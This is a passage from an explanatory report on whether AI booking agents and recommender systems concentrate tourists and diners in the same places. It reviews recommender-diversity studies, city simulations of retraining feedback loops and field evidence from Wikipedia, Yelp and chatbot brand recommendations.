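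Prices in the experiments also did not change in response to earlier bookings. Real hotels usually raise prices when demand surges, and the effect would depend on which agents their guests use. By Kireyev's estimates, a 10% increase would roughly halve the odds that GPT-5.4 chooses a hotel but lower them by only about 4% for the Qwen model. Price-sensitive agents would soon spread their users across other hotels, while agents that barely respond to price would keep sending guests to the same hotel, which would earn more from each.

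Hotels could also adapt to what booking agents favor, for example by getting an eco-certificate or buying a system that answers agents' messages faster. If every hotel did the same, none would gain an advantage, but guests might end up paying for the changes.

None of these experiments included flats among the agents' options, which is the biggest gap for studying rents. To estimate an effect, researchers would need to know how often agents choose short-term rentals over hotels, and in which neighborhoods.

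## Experiments on whether recommenders make people's choices more alike

The hotel experiments tested what agents choose, not how people's choices change once they start using a recommender. Almost all the evidence on that comes from music, films and shopping, where a company can show different recommendations to randomly chosen groups and record what each group does.

"Diversity" can mean several things, which makes the results easy to misread. Individual diversity is how varied one person's choices are. Aggregate diversity is how evenly everyone's combined choices are spread over the options. Suppose three people each eat out three times a month, always at their own favourite restaurant. They then follow an app's recommendations and instead visit the same three popular restaurants, once each. Individual diversity has risen because each person now visits three restaurants instead of one,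 but their choices, which previously didn't overlap, are now identical.

Aggregate diversity hasn't changed, because three restaurants still get three visits each, but it would fall in a larger group. If thirty people gave up thirty different favourites for the same three places, each of the three would get 30 visits a month and the old favourites would lose 90 between them. For people who live nearby, aggregate diversity matters most, because they have little reason to care whether the tourists outside their door also eat somewhere else.

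### Early models and simulations

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, tried to explain why some people think recommenders help shoppers discover new things while others think they make hits bigger. Their simplest model has two products, which could also be two districts. Suppose 70% of visitors would choose the old town and 30% the harbour, but half of all visitors instead follow a recommender that names whichever district has had more visits so far. About 73% of the time, the old town stays ahead and gets all the followers and 70% of the other visitors, or 85% of visits. Otherwise, early luck puts the harbour ahead for good, and the old town gets only 35%.

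The outcome depends heavily on the adoption rate. At 10% adoption, the harbour can't keep an early lead, and the old town's share rises only from 70% to 73%.

Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated 50 shoppers and 50 products. Each shopper preferred products that suited their own tastes but knew about only some of the range. Without recommendations, the Gini coefficient of sales was 0.72. A standard recommender, which suggested whatever was most popular among similar shoppers, raised it to 0.81 and also narrowed what each person bought. A version that gave less weight to overall bestsellers raised it only to 0.74 and increased the average number of different products each shopper bought from 1.67 to 1.83. Individual diversity rose while aggregate diversity fell because people were trying products that similar shoppers had already bought.

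A list of the five bestselling products raised the Gini coefficient to 0.85, more than either recommender did, so a shop that replaced such a list with one of them would have made its sales less concentrated.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users to study the effect of retraining. They compared several common recommenders with an ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes. People with similar tastes should end up with similar things, so they looked for similarity beyond what the ideal recommender produced. When they trained each recommender only once, users became slightly more alike than they would have under the ideal one, then drifted back. When they retrained it repeatedly on choices it had influenced, the excess similarity kept growing, without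 a matching gain in how much users benefited from their choices. Users who lost the most compared with the ideal recommender also tended to become the most like their nearest neighbour, meaning the user most similar to them.

The lack of benefit may depend on the assumption that users already knew, on average, 98% of what an item was worth to them. A recommender could save these simulated users some searching but give them little new information. A tourist who has just arrived in Porto knows much less about its restaurants, and could gain a lot from advice that also makes their choices more like everyone else's. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that some of the harm could be avoided by reweighting the training data to account for the recommender's influence, which made users better off and their choices less alike.

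### A shop with and without recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a randomized experiment that a large retailer ran on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Most users saw no recommendations. One group saw other products that viewers of the same item had viewed, and another saw other products that buyers of the item had bought.

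Sales became more concentrated in both groups that saw recommendations, and more so when the recommendations were based on purchases. In that group, the top subcategory made up 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% without recommendations. The Gini coefficient was 0.80 compared with 0.68 for home and pet products, and 0.90 compared with 0.85 for films, music and books. There was no difference for clothing.

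Individual diversity did not change consistently, perhaps because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks. Still, there were signs that shoppers explored more of the shop, though many of them went to the same parts. With purchase-based recommendations, the top subcategory shared buyers with 61 other subcategories, up from 43.

About half of the users were new to the website, so the recommender had no history for them. On each product page, it gave all the newcomers the same suggestions until they had looked at something else. A tourist who asks an assistant one question in a new chat is in much the same position.

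### Podcasts chosen for each listener

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found nearly the opposite on Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, a neural network picked the ten using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of the same gender, age group and country.

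The personalized recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, each person's listening was 11.5% less diverse across categories such as comedy and true crime, but differences between listeners were 6.0% greater. Plays were also spread more evenly over the top 1,000 podcasts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.642 instead of 0.692. The travel equivalent would be an assistant that sends a jazz fan to three jazz clubs and a birdwatcher to three marshes, when a standard list would have sent both to the cathedral.

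The drop in individual diversity is the least certain of these results. The personal picks led 36% more people to play a podcast, so the listeners in the two groups were not quite alike. When Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened anyway, they still found a drop. The shelf also disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast, so the experiment mostly shows how people make a first choice and can't show what months of personal recommendations would do. The effects faded quickly once the experiment ended.

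### Newer evidence from video platforms

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (*The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, 2025) estimated what would happen if Netflix went back to cruder recommendations. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data on about two million American users and 7,000 titles. To check it, they ran a five-week experiment that randomly made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so, with about a million users in each group. The model predicted fairly well which titles people would switch to, with a correlation of 0.86 between predictions and results.

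According to the model, recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce engagement (the chance that a user watches something on a given day) by 12%. Returning to the type of recommender Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce it by 4%. Either change would also concentrate viewing on fewer titles. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and spread viewing barely more evenly than the current system does. Recommending places at random may likewise do little to relieve a crowded district.

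Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it. The diversity results also come from the model, because the experiment did not test any of these alternatives.

Another recent experiment shows that a short intervention can have a lasting effect on a recommender. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The campaign ran between 1 and 5 am for a week. It increased late-night use by 14.75% among the randomly chosen users it targeted, and their use of the platform stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

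The researchers' explanation is that the platform had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. When these users responded to the bedtime clips, the recommender learned to show them more videos of that kind. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether users became more alike. But if travel recommenders learn the same way, a city's one-week promotion of a district could influence recommendations long after it ends.

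### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when the studies are sorted by what they compared the recommender with:

| Study | Compared with | One person's choices | Everyone's choices together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar, standard recommender | No recommendations | Narrower | More concentrated |
| Fleder and Hosanagar, bestsellers marked down | No recommendations | More varied | Slightly more concentrated |
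| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | No consistent change | More concentrated |
| Fleder and Hosanagar, both recommenders | Top-five list | Not reported | Less concentrated |
| Holtz and colleagues | Podcasts popular with similar people | Narrower | Less concentrated |
| Zielnicki and colleagues | Most popular titles | Not reported | Less concentrated |

In these studies, recommenders concentrated demand compared with no recommendations, but spread it out compared with a list of popular items. The same recommender can do both, so an AI assistant might spread out travellers who would otherwise have followed a guidebook's top ten, while concentrating those who would have explored without recommendations. Its overall effect would depend on how many travellers of each kind use it.

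The amount of personalization matters too. Spotify had data on what music its users liked, and its personalized recommendations made their choices less alike. A recommender without such data can hardly do that. Booking agents with access to someone's emails and past trips could, in principle, be more like Spotify's neural network than like the agents in the hotel experiments, which had little or no information about the user.

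Algorithms also have different effects in the same setting. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, every recommender except NeuMF made each person's purchases more varied but purchases across all users less varied.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the retail experiment's partly because they looked mainly at podcast categories, while earlier researchers looked at sales. This can't explain much of the difference in aggregate diversity, because personalized recommendations also spread demand across individual podcasts, as measured by a Gini coefficient.

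Two weeks may be too short to see some effects. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated years of recommendations using real purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from Last.fm. Higher adoption rates tended to leave individuals with more varied choices at the end of the simulation. But when they held adoption fixed and followed the same people over time, individuals' choices became less varied under every recommender. Comparing heavy and light users on a single day could therefore suggest that recommenders broaden people's choices even while those choices are narrowing.

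### When the goods are places

Most of this research is about things that any number of people can enjoy at once. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, point out that restaurants and other venues are different because people can reach only some of them, each has limited room, and visitors share the space. They built these constraints into a simulation of where city residents eat.

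The media experiments may overstate how much demand could gather at one place, because a podcast can gain a million listeners overnight but a restaurant with 40 seats is limited by its space. They also leave out the harm from crowding, since other listeners don't make a song less enjoyable.

Distance also limits choice. Spotify could recommend the same podcast in Chile and Denmark, whereas a restaurant app has to suggest somewhere the user can get to for dinner. This should keep some demand local, but it does less to spread visitors out in a city where most hotels are in the same few districts, because the guests all choose from the same nearby streets.

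Visitors' time is also limited, so one of the more encouraging retail results is less relevant to travel. Lee and Hosanagar found that niche products lost market share but still sold more than before, because recommendations increased total sales. For example, if a shop sells 100 popular items and 20 niche ones a day, and recommendations raise these figures to 130 and 22, the niche share falls from 17% to 14%, but the makers of niche products are still better off. Recommendations are unlikely to increase the number of dinners a tourist eats in the same way. If the shop's total had stayed at 120, the same fall in share would have reduced niche sales from 20 to about 17.

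Where people choose to go also affects others. The jazz fan and the birdwatcher in the earlier example would make the cathedral less crowded, but people who live near the marshes might not want more visitors. If an assistant sorted visitors very precisely by taste, each district could end up with only one kind of visitor, even if no district was crowded.

Finally, places with few customers can close, whereas a streaming service can keep a podcast with few listeners in its catalogue at almost no cost. A better recommender may find that podcast a larger audience later, but it can't send anyone to a restaurant that has closed.

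## City simulations of recommendation and retraining

Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) write in *The urban impact of AI* that no outside researchers have yet managed to test by experiment how a platform such as Google Maps affects a city. Their paper simulates the effects instead, and Weng and colleagues later did the same with more detailed data and over a longer period.

### How a simulated city works

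Both teams start from real records of who went where, and both repeat roughly the same cycle:

1. They train a recommender on several months of real visits.
2. They go through people's trips one at a time. The time and purpose of a trip stay as they were (lunch on a Tuesday, say), but the simulation chooses the venue.
3. With a probability equal to the adoption rate, the person picks a venue from the recommender's list of suitable places within reach. Venues with higher scores are more likely to be picked.
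4. Otherwise the person chooses without advice, following a fixed rule.
5. After each simulated week, they retrain the recommender on data that include the simulated visits.
6. At the end, they measure how the visits are spread.

The rule in step 4 matters more than it may seem, because it determines what the city looks like without a recommender. Mauro and colleagues use a standard model of human movement in which people either return to a familiar place or explore a new one. The probability of exploring is

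0.6 × *S*^(−0.21)

where *S* is the number of different places the person has already visited. Someone who knows 10 places tries a new one 37% of the time, and someone who knows 100 does so 23% of the time. When people return, they favour the places they have visited most. When they explore, they choose among venues within a distance typical of real trips and favour those with many other venues nearby.

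These explorers are therefore drawn to busy districts but ignore how popular each restaurant is. Real people look at queues, ask friends and read reviews, all of which would concentrate visits even without a recommender. The simulation's baseline is a city with no advice of any kind, so it may overstate how much concentration a recommender adds. In the retail research, recommenders also appeared to increase concentration most when compared with a baseline of no advice.

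The rule also treats everyone alike. Napoli, Karsai and Moro (2026), in *One rule does not fit all*, warn that simple models of movement can fit a whole population well while describing some groups badly. Weng and colleagues avoid the problem by sending any simulated person who ignores the recommender to the venue the real person visited on that trip.

### New York, with seven recommenders

Mauro and colleagues used check-ins from April 2012 to February 2013 on Foursquare, an app where people recorded the places they visited. After cleaning, they had 166,306 check-ins by 1,083 people at 23,459 venues in New York. They trained each of seven recommenders on the first 210 days, then simulated the remaining 94 days, retraining weekly. They repeated this for adoption rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

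Each person's visits became more evenly spread across venues under every recommender, and more so as adoption rose. The average individual Gini coefficient fell from about 0.2 without recommendations to about 0.09 at full adoption of MultiVAE, a neural network. One user mostly visited two venues in western Midtown when nobody followed recommendations, but visited venues around the city when everyone did.

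This coefficient measures how evenly people divide their visits among the places they go to, not how many places they visit. Someone who splits all visits equally between two cafés scores 0, as does someone who visits twenty cafés once each. The fall therefore shows that people relied less on their favourites, which is only part of what most people would call variety.

What happened across the city depended on the recommender:

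| Recommender | How it ranks venues | Concentration across venues as adoption rises |
|---|---|---|
| MultiVAE | Neural network that looks for patterns in people's visit histories | Rises sharply, to a Gini coefficient of 0.70 |
| MF | Summarizes each person and venue as a short list of numbers and matches them | Rises sharply |
| UserKNN | Places visited by people with similar histories | Rises sharply |
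| PGN | Mixes UserKNN with overall popularity and distance | Rises clearly |
| BPRMF | Like MF, but trained to put visited places above unvisited ones | Falls slightly, except at full adoption |
| LightGCN | Neural network trained on the links between people and venues | Falls slightly, except at full adoption |
| ItemKNN | Places similar to those the person already visits | Falls slightly, to 0.44 |

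MultiVAE's 0.70 is about 47% above the level without recommendations, and ItemKNN's 0.44 is about 7% below it. BPRMF and LightGCN are the most interesting cases for the near future because they spread visits out slightly at every tested adoption rate below 1, which a study of full adoption alone would have missed.

Under MultiVAE, people gave up different favourites for the same popular places. The most popular tenth of venues had 33% of all links between people and venues in the original data, and 57% in the simulation with full adoption. However, the 57% counts only visits to places that were new to the person, while the 33% counts everywhere people went. A better comparison would have been the top tenth's share of the new places people tried when nobody followed recommendations.

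The results barely changed when Mauro and colleagues moved the simulation to Tokyo. They also tried retraining MultiVAE every day, and then dropping old visits as new ones came in, but neither made much difference. They never ran a version without retraining, so their results can't show how much of the concentration comes from the feedback loop and how much from simply following a recommender.

### Do people's own choices really become more varied?

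Barlacchi and colleagues, whose team shares a member with Mauro's, call this kind of gain in individual diversity illusory because choices in their shopping and music simulations narrowed over time. Mauro and colleagues don't report how each person's visits changed from week to week, so the same objection could apply to their finding.

Choices became less varied at every adoption rate, including zero, where people never followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the only cause. Some of the narrowing may come from the simulation's rule for unaided choices, which favours what a person has bought or played before.

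The effect of following recommendations should be measured by comparing people who differ in how often they follow them, at the same moment. In that comparison, the recommenders did make individuals' choices more even. But the objection does rule out a forecast that New Yorkers would become steadily more adventurous the longer they used such an app.

Barlacchi and colleagues also found that concentration across all users grew more and more slowly, as if approaching a ceiling. That is consistent with a stable point, but their shoppers could all buy the same product without competing for limited space, as visitors to a café do.

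### Three years in four metropolitan areas

Weng and colleagues used phone location data from October 2016 to March 2017 to simulate 4,000 residents each in the Boston, San Francisco and Detroit areas and 8,000 in the Chicago area. They drew a quarter of the residents from each of four income groups, based on the median income of each resident's home neighborhood. Residents could receive recommendations only for meals out, and restaurants had limited capacity. The researchers repeated each person's six-month schedule to cover three years.

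For each meal, the recommender lists 20 venues that are within a realistic distance of the person's last stop and still have room. A venue's weekly capacity is 1.5 times the number of visits these residents actually made there in the matching week. If they made ten visits to a noodle bar that week, the recommender can direct 15 visits there before it has to suggest other venues. In the main setting, residents follow the recommendations on every food trip.

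The capacity limit makes the simulation more realistic, but it also prevents any restaurant from receiving many times its usual number of customers. This rules out extreme crowding, one of the harms that matter most here. The simulation is therefore much better for studying which places lose visitors than how crowded the popular ones become.

The researchers ran every recommender twice, once with weekly retraining and once with only its initial training. They counted a venue as unvisited if none of the simulated residents had been there in the previous three months. In Boston, the averages for the last six months were:

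| Recommender | How it ranks venues | Unvisited, retrained weekly | Unvisited, trained once | Accuracy | Income segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The person's own most frequent places | 45.8% | 15.1% | 0.322 | 0.353 |
| ItemKNN | Places that share visitors with the person's usual ones | 21.0% | 5.1% | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| UserKNN | Places visited by similar people | 61.8% | 19.3% | 0.271 | 0.225 |
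| Markov | Where everyone tends to go next from that area and type of food | 47.1% | 12.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 |
| Random choice | Any reachable place with room | 3.0% | – | – | 0.163 |
| Real visits | – | – | – | – | 0.291 |

Across the four areas and four recommenders, 21% to 71% of venues went unvisited with retraining, compared with 5% to 30% without it. Retraining thus accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited venues in each case. It also raised the Gini coefficient of visits by 6% to 15%. Without retraining, the share of unvisited venues in Boston levelled off within weeks, but with retraining it was still growing after three years.

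In every area, ItemKNN did best of the four on this measure and UserKNN did worst. In New York, too, ItemKNN spread visits slightly, while UserKNN concentrated them. Two teams using different cities, data and rules for unaided choices ranked these two algorithms in the same order, which makes the ranking more credible than the exact percentages.

### How a café drops out

A venue can disappear from these recommendations without getting any worse. Weng and colleagues retrain the recommender each week on only the last four months of simulated visits, so it stops suggesting a café that nobody has visited in that time. Because residents in the simulation go only where the recommender sends them, the café's visits then stay at zero.

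Chance alone can make a retrained recommender stop suggesting a café. Suppose a recommender sends each of many small cafés an average of three simulated residents every four months, with visits arriving independently. In any four-month period, about 5% of the cafés will have no visitors. A recommender trained only once will still suggest those cafés later, so the share without visitors stays at about 5%. A retrained recommender never suggests them again, so about 37% of the cafés would drop out over three years, or nine periods.

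The exit is permanent only because everyone follows the recommender all the time. Suppose residents follow it on a quarter of their trips, and a café had four real visits, each by a different resident, during a four-month period. Even if the recommender never suggests the café, it loses all four visits only if all four residents are following advice at the time, and the probability of that is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. A café with a single real visit would lose that visit 25% of the time, but the repeated schedule would give it another chance six months later.

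Weng and colleagues tested adoption rates from 25% to 75% in Boston and found that fewer venues went unvisited at lower rates. Deloitte's figures suggest that travellers adopt AI advice at even lower rates, so the range of 21% to 71% is better read as the feedback loop's strongest possible effect than as a forecast.

A restaurant that lost all its simulated customers was counted as "unvisited", but it could still have been full every evening. Weng and colleagues kept the real visits of 65,525 to 290,977 other people in each area, who continued to eat where they had before. All four areas had more food venues than simulated residents, so many restaurants depended on a handful of simulated visits to count as visited.

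Venues were more likely to go unvisited in neighborhoods that already had little activity. When a neighborhood's activity (the logarithm of visits per square kilometre) was one standard deviation higher, a venue's odds of going unvisited were 48% lower. Higher neighborhood income was associated with only 8% lower odds. Visits therefore moved away from places that were already quiet, which agrees with the theoretical example in which a short list widened a small initial gap.

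### The most accurate recommender keeps people apart

Platforms normally choose a recommender by its offline accuracy, or how well it predicts past visits that its own advice did not influence. Weng and colleagues trained each system on four months of real visits and tested it on the next two. The accuracy score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the venue a person visited appears near the top of the system's list.

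UR-POI, which recommends the places each person visits most often, was the most accurate system in all four areas because people tend to return to the same places. It also left people more separated by income than any other system did.

The measure of segregation looks at the other people in the places where someone spends time. If *τ*₁ to *τ*₄ are the shares of that company that come from each of the four income groups, then

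segregation = ⅔ × (|*τ*₁ − ¼| + |*τ*₂ − ¼| + |*τ*₃ − ¼| + |*τ*₄ − ¼|)

The figure is 0 for a person who meets all four groups equally and 1 for a person who meets only one. If 40% of the people a diner meets come from one group and 20% from each of the others, it is 0.2. If 50% come from one group and about 17% from each of the others, it is 0.33.

UR-POI raised average segregation by 15% to 21% above the level in people's real visits. In Boston, residents from the poorest neighborhoods were already the most segregated, and their segregation rose from 0.360 to 0.413. Retraining caused about three quarters of the overall rise, because each week's visits to familiar places made the recommender more likely to suggest them again. ItemKNN stayed close to the real level, while UserKNN and Markov reduced segregation. Choosing at random among reachable restaurants reduced it even more, so distance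 alone did not keep income groups apart.

UserKNN and Markov reduced segregation by sending people to the same places. Under both, residents' visits were 4.4 to 6.2 times as similar to one another as in reality. UserKNN also left the most venues unvisited. A city that judged recommenders only by how well they mixed rich and poor could therefore choose one that left more of its restaurants without visitors.

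Some changes bring improvements with little downside, at least on these measures. Switching from UR-POI to ItemKNN would reduce offline accuracy by 4% to 5%, but it would also lower both segregation and the share of unvisited venues in all four areas. A platform that chose its recommender on accuracy alone would not make the switch.

### Lifting less popular places

Weng and colleagues also tested a correction that a platform could add to its existing recommender. It gives every candidate venue a new score:

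new score = (1 − *λ*) × original score + *λ* × bonus

The bonus is based on 1/log(2 + *n*), where *n* is the number of residents who visited the venue in the last four months, so it is largest for places with few visitors. The original score and the bonus are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. The number *λ* sets the strength of the correction, from 0, where it has no effect, to 1, where only the bonus counts.

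Here is how it might work with four candidates for one person's dinner:

| Venue | Recent visitors | Original score | Bonus | New score, *λ* = 0.2 | New score, *λ* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous bistro | 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Noodle bar | 20 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Family café | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Steakhouse | 20 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The weaker correction leaves the order unchanged but brings the café's score close to the noodle bar's, while the stronger one puts the café first. The steakhouse stays last in both cases because it suits this diner so badly, even though it gets the same bonus as the noodle bar.

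In Boston, the researchers looked for the strongest correction that lowered each recommender's offline accuracy by no more than 15%. With that correction, the share of unvisited venues fell by 54% under ItemKNN, 58% under UR-POI, 73% under Markov and 75% under UserKNN, where it dropped from about 62% of venues to about 15%. Segregation rose by about 1% under Markov and fell by 4% to 14% under the other three.

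A small push has a large effect because it reaches a venue before it drops out of the data. A café that keeps getting a few visitors stays in, so the next version of the recommender can suggest it again. In the example with many cafés, raising the average number of visitors every four months from three to five would cut the share that drop out over three years from 37% to about 6%.

Moving less popular places up the list was enough to reduce unvisited venues with the two recommenders Weng and colleagues tested. To rule out an effect from more random picks, they kept the correction's new order but gave each position on the list its original chance of being picked. This version reduced unvisited venues at least as much as the full correction.

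xQuAD, a more personal method, had very little effect. It adjusts the list to match each person's past share of less popular places, and in Boston the number of unvisited venues changed by between a 9% decrease and a 1% increase. Most people's histories contain few obscure restaurants, so a list that matches them also contains few.

xQuAD has looked better elsewhere. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated repeated retraining on film, music and shopping data. They found that xQuAD and a related method can have lasting benefits if set up well. Their simulated users pick any of 30 recommended items with equal probability, so an obscure film only has to get onto the list. Weng's diners favour the venues with the highest scores, so a restaurant near the bottom of the list gets little from being there.

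The 15% limit applies to offline accuracy, not to diners' enjoyment, which neither the visit data nor the simulation includes. Offline accuracy rewards a recommender for naming the restaurant a person actually went to, so suggesting an unfamiliar place counts as a mistake even if the person would have liked it more. On the other hand, some places have few visitors because the food is bad, and the formula helps them as much as it helps a good new restaurant.

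The researchers checked whether people were sent to venues where they might feel out of place. They counted the venues where the person's own income group accounted for at least half of the other visitors' time. The share of such venues fell by about 8% under ItemKNN and rose under the other three recommenders. But simulated diners always follow the recommendations, so attempts to spread out real visitors are a better guide to whether people would accept the advice.

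The European Union's Digital Services Act gives platforms a reason to run such tests, because it requires very large ones to assess the risks they create for society. Mauro and colleagues point out that Google Maps is one of these platforms. Weng and colleagues propose that platforms simulate the feedback loop before launch and report segregation and unvisited venues alongside accuracy. Ordinary offline tests would measure the accuracy lost through the correction but none of its benefits, which appear only after people have followed the new recommendations.

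### Residents are not tourists

Weng and colleagues simulated only people who had made at least 200 recorded visits and eaten at ten or more different places. A tourist on their first evening in Boston has no recorded visits there, so UR-POI would have nothing to recommend, and ItemKNN, which did best on unvisited venues, would have no usual places to start from. A recommender for newcomers has to rely on what other people do. UserKNN and Markov largely work this way, and they made residents' visits most alike.

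Çelik, Banerjee and Wörndl's *Sustainable Tourism through Locality-Aware Recommendations* cites research on geotagged social media posts which found that tourist hotspots are more central and closer together than the places locals go. The same recommender might therefore draw residents toward the centre but spread tourists out a little, if its list included a few places farther out, because those tourists would have gone to the centre anyway.

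A realistic simulation of tourism would also need people who stay for three days and are then replaced by others with no memory of the city. Few tourists return often enough to form habits, so habits would matter less and the recommender's data would matter more, since the data would be the main thing one week's tourists passed on to the next.

Neither team simulated a language model. Chen and colleagues come closest with their projection for restaurants, but they do not feed the resulting visits back into the models.

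With an assistant, the feedback loop would run through reviews and other web text, probably more slowly than in Weng's simulation. A recommender that uses only the last four months of data can stop suggesting a café after a single bad season, whereas old reviews stay online. An assistant might therefore keep sending people to a place long after a weekly retrained recommender had dropped it, but it might also take much longer to start recommending a new one. To simulate this, researchers would have to track visits, how many diners write reviews, and how soon those reviews change an assistant's answers.

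## Field evidence that advice moves people

In the city simulations, the researchers decided how often people followed a recommendation. Field evidence can show whether advice changes real travellers' plans.

A correlation between reading about a place and visiting it does not show that the reading prompted the visit. *Behind the Content* (2026) tracked 704 French cities from 2018 to 2025 and found that hotels were fuller on days when more people read the city's Wikipedia page on their phones. But for the six attractions it examined in Orléans, the extra reading was concentrated on the day of the visit, because people were looking up places they had already reached.

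### Two paragraphs and a photo

Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues (2020), in *Wikipedia Matters*, avoided this problem with a randomized experiment on 60 Spanish cities that had fairly short Wikipedia pages in Dutch, French, German and Italian. In August 2014 they improved each city's page in two of the four languages, chosen at random. They typically added one photo and about two paragraphs on sights and culture, mostly translated from Spanish.

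Spanish hotels have to record which country their guests come from, so their records show how many nights Germans or Italians spent in each city. If better pages attract visitors, improving only the German page should have increased German stays more than Italian ones. A new festival or a cheap new hotel would probably have attracted visitors from both countries.

Dutch Wikipedia's editors deleted every addition within a day, so the main analysis excludes the Dutch edition. In the other three languages, 93% of the added text remained at the start of the following year.

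During the tourist season, from May to October, the additions raised hotel nights by about 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 19%. When the researchers included the winter months, for which many hotel figures were missing, the estimate fell to between 6% and 7% and was no longer statistically significant. When they replaced the missing figures with zeros, the estimate was about 8% and statistically significant.

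Nearly all of the effect came from the shortest quarter of pages, where hotel nights rose by about a third. Longer pages showed no effect.

An average of 9% is surprisingly high, because it includes every guest from the country, even those who never opened the page. If one guest in ten had read it before booking, the new paragraphs would have had to nearly double the number of such guests to produce that average. So the true effect may well be in the lower half of the interval.

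The additions increased page views by 11% to 12% but had no detectable effect on Google searches for the cities. Hinnosaar and colleagues conclude that the extra demand came mostly from additional reading. Longer pages may also have been easier to find. The improved pages ranked almost eight places higher in Google's results, although nobody had recorded the rankings before the experiment.

The effect is small in absolute terms. The median city in the comparison group had about 3,000 hotel nights a month from the three countries, so a 9% rise would mean about nine more guests a night. The experiment also can't show whether these guests were new to Spain or would otherwise have stayed in another Spanish city. That matters to any city that lost guests, though residents where the guests stayed wouldn't notice the difference.

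The difference between short and long pages suggests that advice matters most for places people know little about. Recommending Charles Bridge to every visitor to Prague probably changes few plans, but an assistant could change many by sending most people who want a quiet spot in Bohemian Paradise to the same group of rocks.

### Half a star on Yelp

The review site Yelp rounds average ratings to the nearest half star, which creates something close to an experiment. A restaurant averaging 3.24 shows three stars and one averaging 3.26 shows three and a half, though their food is probably about equally good. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, Luca (2011) compared restaurants on either side of such thresholds, using revenue data from Washington State, and found that an extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%.

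Ratings affected only independent restaurants, presumably because diners already know what a chain serves. Chains also lost market share where Yelp became more popular. Chen and colleagues project a shift in the same direction if diners start to follow AI recommendations.

Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, used Yelp's rounding of ratings to the nearest half star to study how ratings affect restaurant reservations. An extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, a 49% increase, which implies a rise from about 39% of the time to 58%. The effect was larger when diners had few other sources of information about a restaurant.

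This is compatible with Luca's result, though it looks much bigger. If 38 people want to eat at a restaurant with 40 seats, two more will fill it, and its revenue will rise by only about 5%. Anyone else who wants a table has to go elsewhere, quite possibly next door. A restaurant's sales can therefore understate how many people a good rating brings to its street.

Travellers seem to rely on ratings more than residents do. *The Effects of Online Review Platforms on Restaurant Revenue* found that in Texas, doubling review activity raised a good independent restaurant's revenue by 5% to 19% and lowered a poor one's by a similar amount. The effect was twice as strong around highway exits, where many customers are passing through. It also weakened as restaurants got older.

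New York shows a similar pattern. *Rating systems and increased heterogeneity in firm performance* (Greenberg, Sands and colleagues, 2024) covers the city's restaurants from 1994, before online ratings, to 2013. As ratings spread, performance differences grew among restaurants that served tourists or charged high prices. *Rating platforms drive sales at tourist-area NYC eateries* (Endresen, 2023) reports that sales gaps did not widen in neighborhoods where locals eat. Much else changed in New York over those two decades, so this evidence is weaker than the comparisons based on rounding. Still, both studies suggest that a new source of advice would redistribute trade most on streets that tourists use.

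### After an assistant names a brand

Survey evidence suggests that AI advice already influences what many people buy. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites a July 2026 survey of American adults in which about 57.5% of AI users said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it, and the same share said they had decided against a purchase because of a chatbot. But respondents may misremember, and some would have bought the same thing without asking.

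In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) looked at behavior instead. Volunteers let them record their web browsing and conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers focused on cases where an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had not searched for it, visited its website or looked at it in an online shop during the previous week.

The researchers used earlier weeks as a placebo to estimate what these people would have done without the recommendation. Suppose an assistant recommends a brand of running watch to someone on 29 June. The researchers check whether that person googles the brand in the next seven days. They do the same for the weeks that began on 1, 8 and 15 June, before the recommendation. The estimated effect is the increase over the average of those three weeks.

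| Within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Rise, in points | Rise after a passing mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Viewed the brand at an online retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The confidence intervals are 3.1 to 5.5 points for searches and 1.4 to 3.5 points for website visits. Rival brands the same answers omitted gained only 0.6 points in searches and 0.3 in visits. If people had simply become more interested in running watches, searches for the rivals should have risen more.

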